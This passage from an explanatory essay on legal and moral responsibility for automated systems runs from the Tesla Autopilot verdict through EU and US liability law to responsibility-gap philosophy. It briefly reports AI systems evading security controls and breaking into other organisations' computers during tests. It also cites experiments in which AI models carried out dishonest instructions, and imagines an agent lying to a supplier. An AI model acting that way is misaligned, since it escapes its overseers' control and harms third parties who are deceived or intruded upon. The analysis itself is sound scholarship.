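On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along a two-lane country road in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but it is level 2 on the industry's automation scale, so the driver must watch the road constantly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the system was limited to 45 miles an hour on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control but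 left the steering on, and reached 62.

Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran through the junction and hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

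McGee accepted that driving safely was his job, even with Autopilot on, and he knew it would not stop for signs and traffic lights. But he said he had thought it would stop for a parked car, and he told the jury, "I do feel like it failed me" (Insurance Journal). Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because of what he had expected Autopilot to do (Stempel, 2025).

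### Whether Tesla invited overreliance

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's design and marketing had encouraged McGee's mistake. Their evidence on the design was stronger. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. General Motors restricted its system to suitable roads, and an expert for Tesla admitted Tesla could have done the same. Tesla replied that the comparison was unfair because drivers could use the General Motors system with their hands off the wheel.

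Tesla also judged attention mainly by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. If McGee ignored enough warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot. This happened 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. Each time, he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and then back into drive, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla therefore had records of McGee repeatedly failing to supervise the system, but did not significantly restrict his use of it.

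The evidence on marketing was more mixed. The American road safety regulator found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. A 2016 Tesla advertisement said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". But there was no evidence that McGee had seen it, and the victims' expert, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name confused users. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, though the same share of a million drivers would be 70,000.

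Causation was probably the hardest part of the case. The victims' experts conceded that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The victims' lawyers had a better argument that if the strikeout earlier in the trip had locked McGee out of Autopilot until he got home, he would have been steering when the phone fell. People are presumably less willing to look at the floor when nothing else is steering the car.

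### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. That was four times the $60 million the victims' lawyers had offered to settle for, according to Fortune (2025). McGee had settled with the victims separately.

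The result depended heavily on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing, even if the car had the same defects. Bystanders have a stronger claim than drivers because nobody can blame them for trusting the system.

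In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states support the appeal, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court seems not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

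The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that also supports Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available at the time of manufacture, and the Chamber says that ordinary buyers did not then expect cars to watch them with cameras or brake for hazards outside their lane. More sensitive braking might also have caused crashes by stopping cars for hazards that weren't there. The Chamber adds that manufacturers need not warn people of obvious dangers, such as looking for a phone while speeding. It fears that the verdict will lead companies to leave out safety features, since nobody would have sued Tesla over McGee's phone if the car had lacked Autopilot.

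The victims argue that Autopilot itself made drivers complacent, so its maker had to guard against that. This weakens part of the Chamber's argument, because the danger of looking away from the road is obvious, but it is much less obvious that a car that can detect a parked vehicle will drive into it. The fear about innovation is also weaker for the claim about roads, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot and restricted where it worked. It is stronger for automatic braking, where a design that is safer in one situation might be worse in another.

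The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Florida allows them only for conduct close to manslaughter. It says Tesla met industry standards and kept improving its warnings, and cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a similar case in 2025. Before trial, however, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025).

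The two sides also disagree about Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is normally three times the compensation. The victims calculate the limit from the full $129 million in compensation, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters calculate it from Tesla's share alone. They cite a 2023 ruling in which Florida's Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensation left after subtracting the victim's share of the blame. They also argue that, in a case like this, the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation.

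| Possible outcome | Punitive damages (million dollars) | Tesla pays in total (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 200 | 242.57 |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 0 | 42.57 |
| Tesla is not liable | 0 | 0 |

The court could also order a new trial.

### Moving liability when control moves

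The Miami jury divided responsibility six years after the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle much of that responsibility before a crash happens. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. For each authorised type of car, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes the *authorised self-driving entity* and answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself.

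The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while the car is driving itself. She is immune from prosecution if it speeds or runs a red light, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again once she has had enough time to do so.

A separate 2018 law covers compensation. If a self-driving car causes a crash, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

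McGee would have had no immunity under this scheme, because Autopilot requires constant supervision and so would not have qualified. The Act deals with his kind of mistake by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

The government plans to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027, with pilots of self-driving taxis and buses before then. If it keeps to this timetable, no private driver will have the immunity until late 2027 at the earliest.

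The scheme is weakest at the handover. People who have been supervising an automated system tend to do worse when they have to take over, and a user-in-charge doesn't have to watch at all. She may not be ready to drive when legal responsibility moves to her after a few seconds.

A similar rule for the household agent might make the bank liable for every payment the agent makes alone, and Ana liable for every payment she approves. Ana would know which payments she was liable for, but the bank would have a reason to make the agent request approval whenever a payment looked doubtful. A customer who taps "approve" without reading would then be liable for the riskiest payments.

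### The new European rules

Another approach makes it easier to claim from the manufacturer, whoever was in control. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does this for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, a missing security update, or what the system has learned, as long as the product is still under the manufacturer's control.

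The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
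- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or the causal link is *likely*, and the court will presume it.

The company can rebut each presumption. The disclosure rule would have helped the British subpostmasters, who needed Fujitsu's list of known errors, but the directive does not cover their main losses. It covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. If Ana and her lodger lived in Dublin, he could claim for his furniture, provided he could link the damage to a defect in the agent. She could not use the directive to recover the £1,400, because that loss is purely financial.

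A manufacturer also owes a victim the full amount even if a third party was partly to blame. If the Key Largo crash had happened under these rules and a court had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed their whole loss from Tesla, and Tesla would have had to seek McGee's share from him.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss or discrimination therefore still depend on national laws, which vary.

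### Whether developers of general-purpose agents escape liability

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail under this law. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The law creates no new right to compensation, so claimants still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

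This leaves much uncertainty about who is liable for agents that can do almost anything. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

A developer can resist a claim in several ways. It can argue that it supplied only a component, which the bank chose to connect to people's accounts. In the United States, the maker of a component that is not itself defective is often not liable for how another firm uses it. The developer can also argue that its model is a service, not a product, since American courts have not decided when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, but the parties later settled.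 If the loss is purely financial, the developer can rely on the usual limits on negligence claims.

The Trump administration thinks existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The legal experts cited in the same article are less sure that creators are liable. The main American law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

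Weil's warning fits some cases better than others. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had evaded technical controls during security tests and broken into other organisations' computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was clearly the company running the systems, so the dispute between developer and deployer doesn't arise. A prosecutor would still struggle to prove intent, but a victim could sue for negligence and argue that the tests were badly contained. That claim could also fail if the containment had been reasonable by the standards of the time, and Weil's "no one" comes closest to being right in that case.

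Two proposals in Congress would assign liability differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would require developers to set reasonable limits on their models' ability to break into computers, and would make them liable if they did not. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A developer that showed its limits were reasonable could avoid liability under the senators' bill, leaving the victim to bear the loss, but would still have to pay under Trahan's draft.

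The case for the stricter rule is that developers know most about their models and can spread the cost of rare accidents over many customers, whereas a small business that deploys an agent may be unable to pay for a serious one. Critics can reply, as the Chamber does about cars, that developers would be insuring the public against their customers' recklessness. For example, a bank that ignores the developer's advice and gives an agent unlimited access to accounts has created much of the risk. A rule could meet that objection by letting the developer compensate the victim and then recover a share from the bank, as European product law does for manufacturers. The lodger would then be paid without having to find out which firm was at fault.

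## Whether delegation leaves gaps in moral responsibility

A court can make a firm pay for the lodger's furniture without deciding that anyone behaved badly. The lodger may still want to know whether somebody wronged him. Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a host who serves contaminated food from a sealed tin lacks knowledge, so it would be unfair to blame either.

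Suppose the household agent pays bills on its own and learns from how Ana handles her email. Her gas supplier sends many advertisements, which she deletes unread. After some months the agent starts treating everything from the supplier as advertising, and it deletes a final demand for payment. The supplier cuts off the gas and a pipe freezes. Ana did not know what the agent had learned from her deletions. The bank that offers the agent never saw her email. The developer wrote the program that learns from its users but did not write the rule it learned from Ana.

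### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases where people delegate decisions to autonomous systems, nobody can fairly take the blame.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how it behaves, and anyone who operates it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, its owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
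3. A machine that goes on learning changes the rules it acts on, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a particular situation. If it uses a neural network, nobody can simply read what it has learned.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has more information than she does.
5. Some of the machine's actions are therefore ones that nobody could predict or control, and blaming anyone for them would be unjust.

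One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the lift improves by trial and error, some mistakes are part of how it works and not a flaw in its construction. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws to deal with the gap.

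The third premise is true of particular mistakes but not of kinds of mistake. The developer could foresee that an agent that learns from deletions would sometimes delete something important, even if it could not foresee the deletion of this letter. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it can't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. If the developer took an unreasonable risk, it is to blame for the frozen pipe even though it had never heard of Ana. The remaining gap is smaller than the one Matthias described and consists of harms from risks that were reasonable to take.

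His claim that society can't do without learning machines also fits some cases better than others. A vehicle on Mars has to steer itself because radio signals from Earth take many minutes to arrive, but Ana could pay her gas bill without delegating the task.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

Matthias expected society to keep the machines and live with the gap, but Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the gap is a reason for armies not to use autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be responsible for the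 deaths in it.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious harm want a culprit punished, and will still want this when a robot causes the harm and no human deserves punishment. They may then find a scapegoat or lose faith in the legal system. His argument works even if Matthias is wrong about who deserves blame, because it requires only that people sometimes can't find a culprit who satisfies them. But it is a prediction about psychology, and it may not always hold, because people accept some deaths as accidents.

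### Four replies, tested on the household agent

The most direct reply is that people remain answerable for choosing to delegate. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the human choices behind it. If an agent deletes a company's database, people trained it, gave it permission to delete things and approved its use. In Ana's case, someone at the developer chose to let the agent delete email instead of moving it to a folder, and someone at the bank approved that design. People had full control over those decisions, which are better targets for blame than the deletion itself.

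Ana also made a choice when she let the agent pay on its own. How responsible she is depends on what she could have known. If the bank told her that the agent learned from her deletions and she ignored the warning, she shares the blame. If it told her only that the agent "adapts to you", she had little reason to expect a frozen pipe. Delegating is not careless in itself, and she may have done it because she used to forget bills.

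A second reply is that organisations can be responsible as groups. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this in *Group Agency* (2011), partly by showing that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers at the bank vote on whether the agent passed its tests and on whether customers could recover lost money. The bank will release the agent if a majority says yes to each question. One manager says yes to both, another says yes only about the tests, and the third says yes only about the money. Each question passes two to one, so the bank releases the agent even though two of the three managers think it should not. It would be odd to blame either of the two for the decision, but the bank made it and can be held responsible for it.

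Knowledge can also be spread around an organisation. The bank's complaints staff may have heard about missing letters while its engineers knew that the agent learned from deletions, and nobody connected the two facts. The bank is then at fault for having no way to connect them. But organisations created responsibility gaps long before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems to be at fault. Blaming the group solves this only if the group did something wrong. A bank that tested the agent well, followed up every complaint and was still surprised has the same excuse as a careful person would.

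Somebody could instead accept responsibility in advance. In a 2015 paper on automated warfare, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did, even with no other connection to the act. A director of the bank could likewise promise to answer for everything the agent does alone. The lodger would then know who owed him an explanation, an apology and a repair. But the promise would not make the director guilty, just as agreeing to take the blame for his wife's speeding does not make a man guilty of it. It also matters who accepts responsibility, because the bank could write into its terms that the *customer* accepts it for all the agent's actions, and Ana would agree without reading them.

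Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give a fourth reply, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Matthias himself says the same of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole in a sandstorm. On Simpson and Müller's view, such gaps are tolerable with AI too, provided the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as technically feasible.

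The second requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose people miss ten gas bills in every 1,000 and agents miss only two. If nearly all the agents' misses affect households whose bills arrive in a foreign language, those households may still be worse off than before. Even when the risk falls for everyone, somebody has to decide how low is low enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller seem to leave this to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect. Courts used to rely heavily on doctors' opinions of what counted as reasonable care, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. The lodger has a similar reason not to let the developer alone decide how often he may lose his heating.

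Together, the replies account for most of what goes wrong at the third stage. They do not cover harm caused by a system that was reasonably designed, tested and used. It is hard to see why such harm should trouble the lodger more than a pipe bursting on an unusually cold night, as long as somebody pays for his damaged furniture and tells him what happened.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the debate has confused getting an explanation of what happened with finding someone to blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can have its own gap.

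| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the agent's mistake |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to others | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that she took from an AI system |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | A welfare agency uses a private firm's program and the firm won't disclose how it works |
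| Active responsibility | Seeing and meeting one's duty to prevent harm | A manager considers only the agent's technical benefits |

Systems that don't learn can also cause these gaps. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, yet for years the people who received its debts could not get a proper explanation of them. Closing one gap does not necessarily close another. Engineers might work out, three weeks after the pipe burst, exactly why the agent deleted the letter. The bank could then give the lodger a full account, but this would not show that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. Once the bank knows the cause, it has a duty to prevent a repeat and will have no excuse if the same thing happens to another family.

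The division also shows a weakness in relying on compensation. A rule that always makes the developer pay would help the lodger, but a rich company might treat the payments as a running cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such laws can distract from blame and prevention. They may underrate how much a large bill makes a company more careful, but they are right that the law can't punish every careless decision, especially when luck prevents any harm.

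### Meaningful human control

Their preferred remedy is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions. Both apply to the software, people and procedures together, not just the software.

*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Ana deleted advertisements because they bored her, not because she had stopped caring about the heating. An agent that deletes a final demand copies her behaviour without responding to her reasons. The software itself doesn't have to understand those reasons. The bank could meet this part of the condition by having a clerk ring Ana whenever a regular payment fails to go out.

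*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to meet two conditions. She must know enough about what the system can and can't do, and she must be aware that others may rightly hold her to account for it and be able to live up to that role. The bank fails this test if an engineer knows that the agent learns from deletions but can't delay its release, while a manager can delay the release but knows nothing about deletions.

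Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs could be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it. The household agent could also be under such control, even at the third stage, if it paid only familiar suppliers and a competent person at the bank was accountable for it. But an agent at the second stage could fail the tracing condition if Ana approved payments that neither she nor anyone at the bank understood.

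The conditions are more useful for finding faults in a design than for resolving conflicts. Ana may want the agent to keep spending down while the lodger wants it to keep the radiators on. Tracking requires a list of the people affected and their reasons, but the list doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority. How much knowledge is "enough" is also a matter of judgement. An arrangement that meets both conditions can still cause a harm for which nobody is to blame, although at least someone will be able to explain it.

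### Blaming the nearest person

A firm that has to name a responsible person may name the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a human operator is blamed for a failure despite having had little control over the system. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

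One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic system had started, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But no instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water there was, so they had to infer it from a misleading reading. A clogged filter had set off the accident, and the managers had known about the problem for weeks but had not shut down the reactor to fix it.

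Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but complains that "human error" rarely includes the errors of the people who designed the control room or put off the repair. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Crumple zones seem more likely when an accident is immediately famous and somebody was visibly at the controls.

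Workers who pass on an AI system's decisions can end up in a milder version of this position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors used AI systems as assistants and still made the final decision, but the five finance workers had to tell customers about loan decisions that a program had made. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he didn't know why. Two branch managers had seen the program turn down people whose bankruptcies followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster, and they had few ways to record those circumstances or change the result.

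Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for decisions they no longer make. The finance workers describe what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in moral accountability, because customers wanted reasons that the workers could not give. They do not describe being blamed for a disaster, as the operators at Three Mile Island were. The sample is small, and the researchers did not interview the customers or the people who bought the systems. But customers know only these workers by name, so workers in this position would be easy to blame if a lending program turned out to discriminate.

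Some current advice to companies could make this worse. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed a panel of 29 experts in September, and 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The resulting recommendations included naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system of developers and deployers instead of the agent alone. The first is much easier to follow, because a company can simply put a junior employee's name on a form. The tracing condition is a useful check because it rules out anyone who lacks the knowledge or the power to do the job. If the bank named the clerk who answers Ana's calls, it could blame the clerk for decisions that nobody controlled.

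### Delegating with a vague goal

Operators and clerks can be blamed unfairly, while people who delegate may escape blame they deserve by leaving the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when they can delegate in this way.

The first experiment had 597 participants. Each saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six each time paid 60 cents however the die fell. The researchers randomly assigned people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program, in one of three ways, to report for them. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were almost the same.

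| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to state what they wanted, the more of them cheated. The figure for the dial needs some care, because only the most accurate of its seven settings counted as honest, and someone who moved it a single notch was classed as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories. The first experiment also assigned people at random, so dishonest people could not have chosen the dial.

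Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without thinking of themselves as liars. That is plausible, but participants' answers to questions about their moral feelings showed no clear pattern. The stakes were also tiny, and some people may have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission to choose that setting.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions for the die task asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task. They carried out about 60% in a task where people could under-report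 their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

For Matthias, a person who can't predict what a machine will do has an excuse, but these experiments suggest that some people will choose to be unable to predict it. Somebody who sets a dial to "maximize profit" may not know which rolls the program will misreport, but she has good reason to expect it to misreport some. English and American criminal law can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she had known it, and it seems fair to assign moral blame the same way. Ana's ignorance excuses her when the agent deletes a letter, but it would not excuse her if she told the agent to get the gas bill down "whatever it takes" and it told the supplier that she was seriously ill.

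An agent that works without approval is useful only if it can fill in details, so vagueness alone can't be the test. "Get the gas bill down" is an innocent instruction. It matters more whether Ana could have expected a dishonest method and whether she had an easy way to rule it out. She probably did, since the most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried on the AI models was a plain ban on the particular kind of cheating, added at the end of the user's instructions. Ana could write "don't tell the supplier anything untrue" in a few seconds.

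Because the models obey, the delegator has more to answer for. A human assistant may refuse a dishonest order, and one who obeys shares the guilt. An AI model that obeys takes none of the blame, so the share an assistant would have borne falls on the person who gave the order, and perhaps on a developer who knew the model would carry it out. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret them. They also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the later experiments said they would prefer in future.
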